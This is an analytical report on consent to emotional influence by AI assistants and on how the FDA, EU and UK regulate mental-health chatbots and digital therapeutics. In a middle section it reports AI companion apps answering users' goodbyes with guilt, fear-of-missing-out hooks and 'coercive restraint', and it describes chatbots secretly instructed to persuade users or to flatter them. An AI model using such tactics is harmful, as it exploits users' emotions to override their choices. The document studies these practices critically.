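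She also has to understand what she reads. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) describes how dense legal language overwhelms people, who then agree to terms without fully understanding them. Short, plain wording doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) told most participants whether a person or an AI had written some relationship advice, and reminded them three times. They still excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions.

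Consent to a meditation app is easy to keep voluntary, because people who don't want the app can choose not to download it. With a general-purpose assistant, the emotional influence comes with other help, such as preparing a tax return, so refusing the influence may mean losing the help. For the choice to be free, the assistant would need a mode that does taxes equally well without the emotional influence.

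Capacity is the ability to understand and weigh what matters to a particular decision, and it can change from hour to hour. Distress alone doesn't remove it, and treating every crying adult as incompetent would be insulting and impractical. But the people who would benefit most from being calmer are often the least able to study the terms. Children's capacity raises separate problems, which is why most of the bans protect only children.

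### Deciding in a mood the system made

Surgeons ask for consent before the anaesthetic can affect the patient's judgment. A mood-changing assistant can't separate consent from treatment as easily, because each session alters the emotional state in which the user decides about the next one.

The woman agrees to ten minutes with the assistant at two in the morning. By the end she feels soothed and rather close to it, and when it asks whether she would like to go on, she says yes. Her answer is supposed to authorise the assistant's influence, but that influence is part of the reason she gave it. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues supports this worry, as it found that warm versions of an AI left people more inclined to seek AI companionship.

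*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, concludes that no amount of information can make consent meaningful if hidden influence produced the decision. Asking the user whether the decision feels like her own won't reveal the influence. Farina cites experiments in which people reported consciously willing an action when they had not.

But this argument could also rule out consent that seems valid. A patient on antidepressants decides whether to renew the prescription in a mood that the drug helped to produce, and she is often better able to decide than when she started. Similarly, a person can probably judge an assistant better when calm than when sobbing. So a changed mood doesn't invalidate consent by itself. It matters whether the change leaves the person more or less able to weigh the reasons for stopping, and whether they would also agree after the effect has worn off.

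So one practical test is to ask her again at lunchtime, after a few days without the assistant. Her agreement means a good deal if she still says yes then, but much less if she only ever says yes late at night, just after the assistant has soothed her. However, the test would miss slower changes in what she wants.

### A week on Facebook in 2012

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week without asking them. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. Facebook hid friends' positive posts from some users and negative posts from others, and each such post had between a 10% and 90% chance of being hidden every time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

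People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effects were tiny, from d = 0.001 to 0.02, but Kramer and his co-authors argued that, across all of Facebook, even d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The researchers measured words rather than feelings, so some users may have kept good news to themselves out of tact when their friends seemed glum.

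The argument that followed was mostly about consent. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock were based at the time, decided that the work didn't fall under its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the federal rules on research, but worried that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

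Defenders of Facebook's experiment on its users pointed out that the company filters everyone's feed anyway, for commercial reasons and with unknown emotional effects. According to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014), defenders tended to weigh the benefits of such experiments against the harms, while critics asked what gave the scientists the right to turn users into subjects at all. In *Unexpected expectations* (2019), Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler read the public's comments on news articles and found fundamental disagreement about what Facebook is and what relationship users should have with it.

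The defenders make a good point, but it counts against Facebook's everyday filtering as much as it excuses the experiment. If the filtering carries the same emotional risk, users haven't given meaningful consent to that either. *Untangling research and practice* similarly argues that the fuss over consent forms missed what had upset people, including the company's ordinary conduct. *Laying the groundwork* describes a teaching session that uses the case to ask whether Facebook met the conditions of information, comprehension and voluntariness. It is hard to see how it met any of them, since people can't understand or refuse an experiment they have never heard of.

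The effect was tiny, so serious harm to any one user was unlikely, but users still hadn't consented. A chatbot that answers one person directly can have a much larger effect.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the company a last chance to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to these goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app. In each one, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

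Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, was designed for wellbeing, and none of its 200 replies used these tactics. De Freitas also co-authored a trial of Flourish, but generous interpretation is unlikely to explain a count of zero. The result shows that companies can avoid these tactics if they want to.

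The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
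| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
| Coercive restraint | The companion "grabs" the user's arm | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
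| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3.2% | Not tested |
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

The promise of "one more thing" kept people talking by making them curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, probably because they were telling Jessie off. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. One person, told "No, you're not going", offered to come back after eight that evening.

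An extra 82 seconds is a small loss. The experimenters also decided when people said goodbye, so nobody knows how many would have chosen to leave then. And it is hard not to reply to "one more thing," whereas "take care" closes the conversation. Still, the study shows that staying is poor evidence of wanting to stay, so a company that treats longer sessions as proof of its users' approval will sometimes be counting people who are trying to leave.

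The market may not correct this. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the farewells and rated how they would respond. Emotional neglect and coercive restraint made them much more inclined to quit the app. They rated the curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more inclined to quit.

### Does telling people cure the problem?

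A company might fear that telling people a reply came from an AI would make it less comforting, and it would be partly right. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after receiving them, when they were labelled as human rather than AI.

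But much of the benefit seems to remain when people know a reply comes from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labeled. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between a human and an AI. In three studies, participants picked the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. Festor and colleagues found that labels had little effect, though their participants were judging advice written for somebody else. Companies therefore have no good excuse for hiding that a comforter is an AI.

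Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from its influence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know this. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade them to support a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label.

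A third group also saw the chatbot's purpose and its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, and the shift fell to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) likewise found that warning people that AI models may have motives to persuade cut political persuasion by about half.

Politics is quite different from emotional support, however, and the experiment that comes closest to such support is less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but they felt just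 as understood, and the warning didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. People may find it easier to argue with a claim about housing policy than with a flattering account of themselves. Or the sycophancy warning may have been too vague, since it described only what the chatbot "may" do, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the instructions their chatbot was following. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing people the chatbot's instruction to take their side. Until then, disclosing the purpose of emotional influence looks worthwhile but unproven as a protection, and a label that says only "AI" looks close to useless for people who already know they are talking to one.

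Repeated reminders could do harm. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius warns that telling isolated people that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. Her warning is an opinion with some research behind it, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to time reminders carefully.

Secrecy seems to be a large part of what bothers people about emotional AI. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports on focus groups with 46 people and a survey of 2,068 UK adults. Large majorities worried about manipulation through social media that profiles emotions and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice. In the focus groups, people objected to systems that covertly exploit users' weaknesses. They might feel differently about a chatbot they had asked for help, so the survey doesn't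 show that the public rejects emotional AI in general.

### Four practices from medicine

Medicine has had to deal with treatments that alter the patient's judgment, and with comfort that depends partly on what the patient believes. Its solutions are imperfect, but an AI assistant could borrow from them.

Consent to psychotherapy covers a purpose and a range of methods. The therapist explains early on what the treatment involves, what the alternatives are and when she would have to break confidentiality. The client doesn't approve each sentence in advance, and couldn't, because neither of them knows what the therapist will say next week. An assistant could ask for this kind of consent when a conversation turns emotional. If a woman came for help with an email to her husband's lawyer and started describing how wretched she felt, it could ask whether she wanted to calm down, talk it through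 or just finish the email. This would suit people who start confiding in a general-purpose assistant without having signed up for emotional support. However, an assistant may not notice when someone agrees without understanding, as a therapist often can.

The relief a placebo gives may depend on a false belief. Medical ethics now largely rejects giving placebos deceptively, even to patients who would feel better. But there are honest ways to use them. People in drug trials agree that they may get a placebo without learning which pill they have, and in some studies patients have reported relief from pills openly labelled as placebos. An assistant could also explain once that it will slow its voice to help the user settle, and then do so without announcing it each time. It shouldn't tell the user it missed them just to make its comfort more effective, though Rubin and colleagues' results show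 why a company would be tempted to have it do so.

Advance instructions let people decide while they are well. Some people with bipolar disorder, for example, write down how they want others to treat them during an episode, sometimes including which of their own refusals to override. These are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Instructions to an assistant could be modest. The woman might tell it on a calm afternoon to end conversations at midnight, or to save any message to her husband as a draft until morning.

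A person who gives instructions while calm may know less than she will when she is upset, as with the man who asked to be kept calm before he discovered his missing overtime. An assistant can follow an instruction to influence her less, or to let her leave sooner, with little risk. It should be much more careful with an instruction to keep soothing her when she objects, and no earlier instruction should stop her from leaving. Clinicians who override a refusal are bound by legal safeguards and answer to colleagues, but a chatbot company generally has neither check.

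Renewed consent means asking again as circumstances change, as a doctor does when reviewing a long-term prescription. Every month or so, an assistant could show the woman how much time she now spends with it and whether her mood on ordinary mornings has improved. It could then ask whether to continue, and return to its plain mode if she didn't answer. It should ask in the daytime and in neutral words, because a question like "Do you still want me?" would pressure her to continue. It should also ask infrequently, because people who are asked too often would go back to clicking "agree" without reading.

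### Consent to being read

A system has to infer a person's feelings before it can regulate them, and someone may want the help without wanting those inferences recorded. Users can't choose what the system infers from the words they type. A user may mention only that she has slept badly, and the system may store an estimate that she is becoming depressed.

Voice seems a more intimate source than text because people have less control over a tremble than over a sentence. But turning off the microphone protects users less than it appears to, since PAIR estimated fairly well from text alone how good or bad its users felt. *On manipulation by emotional AI* describes inference from text and inference from faces, voices and bodies as two routes to the same kind of profile. The law often treats these routes differently, although it makes little difference to a user which one was used to infer that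 she is desperate. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work, for instance, covers only biometric data.

False identities make the problem worse. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people shared more personal information when they believed that a chatbot was a person. A company that let them believe it would be collecting confidences that some of them would not have given to a machine. (Laestadius and her co-author argue that people often confide in chatbots precisely because they aren't human, so the effect probably depends on who is confiding and why.)

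Consent is weakest for later uses of emotional data. Pi and colleagues list the exploitation of emotional data among the risks of AI that builds long relationships with its users. *On manipulation by emotional AI* notes that Amazon's patents describe using emotion in the voice to tailor services, adverts and products. A woman who tells an assistant that she can't bear to be alone has agreed, at most, to let it use that to answer her, not to be shown adverts for dating apps later. Utah's restrictions on selling users' messages and using them to target adverts follow this reasoning, but apply only to mental health chatbots.

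An assistant could ask separately for permission to estimate a user's feelings during a conversation, to remember the estimate, to train future models on it, and to share it with anyone else. The user might reasonably accept the first and refuse the rest, and refusing shouldn't make the help worse. Deleting a conversation should also delete the estimates drawn from it. Training is the hardest to undo because a company can't easily remove what one person confided from a finished model, so it should get permission first rather than rely on an opt-out.

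Her consent also can't cover the other people she talks about. In these conversations she discusses her husband's temper, his drinking and his new girlfriend, and nobody has asked for his consent.

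## When does a mood-changing product count as a medical device?

Patients don't have to work out for themselves whether a new drug is safe, because a regulator has usually checked it first. People who confide in an AI system would have similar protection if the law treated the system as a medical device. The law rarely does, because that classification depends more on what companies promise than on what their products do to people.

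Under US law, a product is a medical device if it doesn't work mainly through chemical action, as a drug does, and its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect "the structure or any function of the body". FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets out this definition, which can cover software as well as machines.

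The words about bodily functions, read literally, could cover an app that calms people down, since calming someone slows her heart. But in 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition if its purpose is "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. As written, the exclusion does not depend on how risky the software is or how strongly it affects people.

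Much therefore depends on intended use. The FDA looks for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. It can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, so a disclaimer doesn't always keep a product from counting as a device. Suppose a company writes "not a medical device" in its terms, but its chatbot scores users on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, and its adverts appear beside searches for panic disorder. The FDA could reasonably conclude that the company intends the chatbot to treat anxiety. In most cases, though, the company's claims are the easiest evidence to find, and the company controls them.

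### Where wellness ends and treatment begins

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, explains how the agency applies the exclusion. A general wellness product must be low-risk and have only wellness uses. Companies may claim that it promotes relaxation, helps manage stress or boosts self-esteem. For example, the FDA does not consider software that plays music to "soothe and relax" people to be a device. The policy does not cover claims to help treat an anxiety disorder.

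Some wellness products may mention a disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it and the company words the claim cautiously. For example, a company may advertise that tracking sleep, work and exercise with its app, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". If the company changed the claim to "helps treat anxiety disorders", the app would count as a medical device, even if its code stayed the same.

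The FDA wrote its risk test with physical injury in mind. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The examples include sunlamps, lasers and electrical brain stimulation, but not dependence on a chatbot. The FDA also warns that coverage under the policy is no evidence that a product is safe or effective.

The 2026 revision kept the formal definition but gave companies more leeway over what qualifies, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). The change matters most for wearables. A wristband that estimates heart rate variability may now count as a wellness product if the company intends the reading only for wellness and doesn't use it to guide medical care. That could cover a simple closed loop, in which the band detects signs of stress and suggests a breathing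 exercise.

The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the revision also introduces some ambiguities. One seems to be that the new passage on sensors rules out references to specific diseases, but the FDA's sleep tracker example mentions anxiety.

### One conversation, offered three ways

Suppose a company builds a short chat that prompts the user to describe what upset her, leads her through two minutes of slow breathing, and then helps her see the event differently. The company could offer the same chat in three ways.

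| How the company offers it | Probable status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Unwind after a stressful day" | Not a device | Stress management is a wellness purpose, and the company mentions no disease |
| "Treats generalised anxiety disorder" | A device that needs authorisation, probably in the middle risk class | The company claims to treat a disease |
| No claim; a general-purpose assistant does it when a user mentions that she is anxious | Not a device, on current practice | The company offers the assistant for many tasks and gives it no medical purpose |

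Small changes could alter these answers. If the company offered people with diagnosed anxiety only a daily coping exercise, the FDA might consider the product a device but choose not to enforce its device requirements. If the company advertised its assistant as a remedy for panic attacks, the assistant would look more like a device too.

A woman with an anxiety disorder could use any of the three versions and get the same relief or the same harm. The law still has good reasons to look at claims. A regulator can read a claim before the product goes on sale, whereas establishing the product's effects takes trials, and those effects differ from person to person. Claims also change what people do. Someone who reads that an app treats anxiety disorders is more likely to stop looking for a therapist than someone who reads that it will help her unwind.

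However, this test encourages companies to make weaker health claims. A company that thinks its chatbot relieves anxiety disorders can pay for a trial and apply for authorisation, or it can market the chatbot for "stress" and skip both. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She was talking about medical technology in general, but the temptation is at least as strong in mental health, where "stress" and "anxiety" mean much the same thing to many customers.

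### Risk classes, routes to market and enforcement discretion

The FDA assigns each device to one of three classes according to its risk. Unless they are exempt, device makers must follow general controls, which means registering with the agency, maintaining a quality system and reporting certain problems. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices are usually also subject to special controls, such as requirements for clinical data or particular warnings on the label. Class III is for devices with the highest risks.

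A company whose device does need review has three main routes to market:

- **Premarket notification, or 510(k):** the company shows that a low- or moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo classification:** the company asks the FDA to classify a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no such equivalent.
- **Premarket approval:** the company independently demonstrates that a high-risk device is safe and effective.

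The company with the anxiety chat might try the 510(k) route, because the FDA has already authorised some behavioural therapy software. But that software doesn't use AI, and a generative model can produce replies that nobody has tested, so the FDA might well require the De Novo route instead. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, most of them available only on prescription, and it generally expected controlled trials.

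The FDA can also choose not to enforce requirements that may legally apply, which is called enforcement discretion. It does this for software that gives psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious, and for software that sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. Unlike excluded wellness software, these products may still be devices, so the FDA could later decide to enforce those requirements.

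Customers can't easily tell which kind of product they have. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association therefore wants a public list of authorised products and those under enforcement discretion (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). Such a list would be cheap and useful, whatever else the FDA decides.

### What the FDA's advisers said in November 2025

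On 6 November 2025 the FDA gave its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, a hypothetical case. An adult with major depression has refused therapy, and a doctor prescribes a language model that acts as a therapist. The manufacturer then wants to sell it without a prescription, have it diagnose people who have never seen a doctor, extend it to several conditions related to sadness, and offer it to people under 22.

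*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the panel grew more uneasy with each step. Some members thought a prescription version could help people who were waiting for a clinician, but others wanted a clinician to review the conversations. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center accepted that something is better than nothing, "but only if the benefits outweigh the risks". That is a fair reply to the access argument, which tends to assume that a chatbot is at worst useless.

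The psychiatrist John Torous asked whether researchers should compare such a device with a chat about something else, a medicine, or a walk. The panel also favoured long follow-up and measures of how well people function in daily life, according to BakerHostetler's *FDA Seeks Guidance From The Digital Health Advisory Committee On AI* (2025).

Members were warier of sales without a prescription. Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist, would allow them only for mild depression. Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use the product. For comparison, the Therabot trial followed 210 people for eight weeks. When the discussion turned to children, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America suggested that a version for children should switch itself off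 after a set time.

The panel's caution applied to a product presented as therapy. At the same meeting, Wright cited a survey in which 48.7% of US respondents with a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support in the past year. The panel would hesitate to let a depressed adult buy a tested therapy chatbot at a pharmacy, although depressed adults can already ask an untested assistant for the same help.

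### Selling first and applying later

In January 2026 the FDA began taking applications for TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the pilot that lets companies such as Limbic offer devices before authorisation. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires the device to support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment without posing a potential for serious risk. Eligible conditions include anxiety and depression. Companies may offer the device only within a particular Medicare payment model, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

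The agency plans to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It had chosen four manufacturers in total when MedTech Dive reported that Limbic and SonderMind had joined the pilot. Limbic's telephone service, Unpacked, is only for English speakers and is unsuitable for people with any of several conditions. SonderMind's app supplements therapy or medication, and people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder shouldn't use it. These limits are sensible, but because of them the agency will learn little from the pilot about the people most likely to come to harm.

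TEMPO is a reasonable way to learn about products that a clinician is watching, but it has two weaknesses. The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list of helpful information doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, TEMPO's results would be as hard to interpret as those of the PAIR study. The FDA may also agree, case by case, not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. Companies may still ask for consent, but patients trying an unauthorised AI therapist have a particularly strong claim to know that it is unauthorised.

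No generative AI device for mental health appears to have FDA authorisation yet, and taking part in TEMPO does not count as authorisation. Soon after the agency published its discussion paper in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

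The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper stresses that it is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. Its main idea is to judge a device's risk on two axes.

One axis is how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions: giving information without directing the user, directing her to do something, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting on its own. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. That harm could range from very little, if the user is talking about a bad day at work, to death, if she is suicidal.

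A conversation can move along both axes within minutes. In the breathing chat, the system might begin by mentioning that many people find slow breathing helpful and end by telling the user that she doesn't need to see a doctor. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises this problem and asked for comments on systems that become more directive as a conversation continues. It also asked whether devices for patients are riskier than devices for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer.

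The FDA is considering testing these devices in a way similar to how medical schools test doctors. Standard tests would first assess a device's knowledge, communication and safety. The company would then confirm that the device works in practice, using anything from past patients' messages to a new clinical trial, depending on the risk. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

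That trade has some appeal for emotional support, since trials of a few hundred people can't detect rare harms. But monitoring detects only the harms someone looks for, and a user who is growing dependent on a chatbot she enjoys is unlikely to report a problem. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it, and that monitoring after sale may require new legal powers. A device can also change when another company updates the underlying model, and the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect such updates.

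The FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the question that matters most for general-purpose assistants. It also doesn't explain how its two axes relate to the existing device classes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out both omissions.

#### A split in the comments

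The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups want clear limits on the agency's reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the FDA should decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and shouldn't presume that tools are riskier because patients use them. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". This is a good point, but the boundary between stress and anxiety disorders, which keeps many of these products outside the FDA's reach, already encourages this.

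Groups representing doctors and other providers are more concerned about who takes the blame, and want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some patient advocates would go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of AI companions and chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

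None of these groups is likely to get a quick answer. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but took years to follow it with key guidance. However, the agency's guidance list for the current fiscal year includes clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its intended purpose, as shown in the manufacturer's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. According to its preamble, software for general purposes or for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a device. British rules grew out of older EU law and use much the same test. The three versions of the breathing chat would therefore probably each have the same status in the EU and Britain as in the United States.

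The EU, the UK and the United States differ more in how they assess medical devices than in how they define them. In the EU and the UK, independent bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class, while in the United States the FDA usually decides. The EU's AI Act adds further protection by banning harmful manipulation, whether or not a product is a medical device.

### Do the most widely used systems escape?

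*Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), by the research institute Data & Society, reports that language models regularly serve as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. Many developers, it says, deliberately use labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid having their products classified as medical devices.

Critics are right that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's reach, even though huge numbers of people use them for support. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT and a specialised therapy app had similar effects on depression, yet the therapy app's maker has far more reason to worry about device law. The accusation that companies deliberately avoid regulation fits some companion and wellness apps better than it fits general-purpose assistants, whose makers can call them general-purpose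 because they have many uses.

Defenders of the intended-use test can reply that if an effect on mood were enough to make something a medical device, the FDA would have to review self-help books, love songs, and many films and shows. A sad film can change someone's mood more than most chatbots do.

A test based on effects alone fails for this reason, but legislators could use a narrower one that covers software that estimates a person's emotional state and adapts its behaviour to change it. That would include PAIR and leave out films and books. It might also include a playlist that follows a listener's mood, and regulators would have to decide whether an assistant that comforts people as a by-product of its training qualifies. Companies would still argue about the boundary, but it would be better placed than one based on effects alone.

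Another option is to count actual use as evidence of intent. Wright has asked the FDA to update its rules on the gap between intended and actual use. If a company's own data showed that millions of people used its assistant to manage depression, and it trained the assistant to keep them coming back, it could hardly claim that this use was unrelated to its intentions. But companies might then avoid collecting such data, and the rule might also cover search engines and online forums, which people with depression rely on too.

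Even with a better test, device authorisation would suit general-purpose assistants poorly. The FDA usually authorises a product for a specific condition and group of patients, while an assistant has countless uses and may change every few months. A company facing that process might simply stop its assistant from discussing feelings, which would hurt people who have nobody else to tell. Intended use is a defensible way to decide which companies must prove that a treatment works, but the rest should still have to follow rules against manipulating users or begging them to stay. Legislators can impose those rules without calling an assistant a medical device.

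## What authorised digital therapeutics and closed-loop implants had to show

A few companies have asked regulators for permission to claim that their software, known in the industry as a digital therapeutic, treats a mental illness. Most digital therapeutics consist of lessons and exercises on a phone, so they are much simpler than chatbots, but their makers had to produce evidence that companion apps and general-purpose assistants have never needed. Brain implants that detect and respond to depression face even stricter conditions, and are the closest precedent for a machine that adjusts someone's mood automatically.

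### The rules for therapy software

In September 2017 the FDA authorised reSET, a Pear Therapeutics app for people with addictions. According to Inside Health Policy, the agency relied on a 12-week trial of 399 patients, who knew whether they had the app. The decision created a new class, the "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders", with its own regulation (21 CFR 882.5801). Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists later devices in the class for insomnia, postpartum depression, generalised anxiety and major depression, all prescription-only.

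The regulation sets special controls of three kinds:

- **Clinical data:** the company must describe a form of behavioural therapy that researchers have validated for the disorder, then show that it works as the device delivers it. Putting "based on CBT" on the label isn't enough.
- **Software:** the company must specify in detail what the software does, test it, analyse what could go wrong, and show that it actually carries out the therapy.
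- **Labelling:** patients and doctors must get suitable instructions and warnings.

Scott matches these controls to three risks: the treatment may not work and the patient may get worse as a result, the software may fail and delay access to treatment, or people may use it wrongly. Scott does not list dependence, although the FDA lists "screen addiction" as a risk for a related class of software that treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The omission matters little for a short course of lessons, but it would matter much more if the class came to include a chatbot that people can talk to all night.

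The company's duties continue after the product goes on sale. It must report certain adverse events and product problems, while patients and clinicians may report them voluntarily. The company can agree a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which lists changes the company may make later without a new application. For generative AI, the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) suggests that such a plan should set boundaries for automatic updates, track performance over time and tell users when the software has changed.

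### How to build a fake app

People in psychiatric trials often improve a good deal on a placebo, so the FDA usually expects a company to compare its software with a sham or another active control. Ideally, the sham matches the real app in how it looks and feels and in how long and how often people use it, and differs only in the ingredient that is supposed to work.

A sham treatment is harder to make than a sugar pill. People will guess what it is or drop out if it is too dull, but a sham that is too good may treat them, as the workbook in Limbic's trial may have done.

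The company must also choose its main outcome, or primary endpoint, before the trial starts, because one that measures twenty outcomes and reports only the best will often find an apparent benefit by chance.

Click Therapeutics developed both Rejoyn, which treats depression, and Motivista, known during development as CT-155, which treats the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation and pleasure.

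| | Rejoyn | Motivista |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 30 March 2024 | 30 July 2026 |
| For | Adults of 22 and over with major depression who take antidepressants | People of 18 and over with schizophrenia, under a clinician's care, whose other symptoms are stable |
| Course | 18 sessions over 6 weeks | Daily use for 16 weeks |
| People randomised | 386 | 457 |
| Sham | A memory game with shapes | An app with educational lessons about schizophrenia |
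| Average change in symptom score | −9.03, against −7.25 with the sham | −6.8, against −4.2 with the sham |
| Difference | −1.78 (p = .0568) | −2.6 (p = .0003) |
| Primary endpoint | Missed | Met |

### Rejoyn missed its endpoint and reached the market

Rejoyn combines short lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy with a memory exercise that uses pictures of emotional faces. The trial's sham version replaced the faces with shapes and left out the lessons, so the results can't show which part of Rejoyn caused any benefit.

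The primary endpoint was the change after six weeks on the MADRS, a depression scale from 0 to 60 that trained assessors score. The company had set a significance threshold of p < .049, but the summary that FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter gives p = .0568 and states that the result was not statistically significant. An analysis of everyone randomised, with estimates in place of missing scores, found a difference of 2.12 points (p = .0211). But companies name the main analysis in advance so that they can't choose the most favourable one later.

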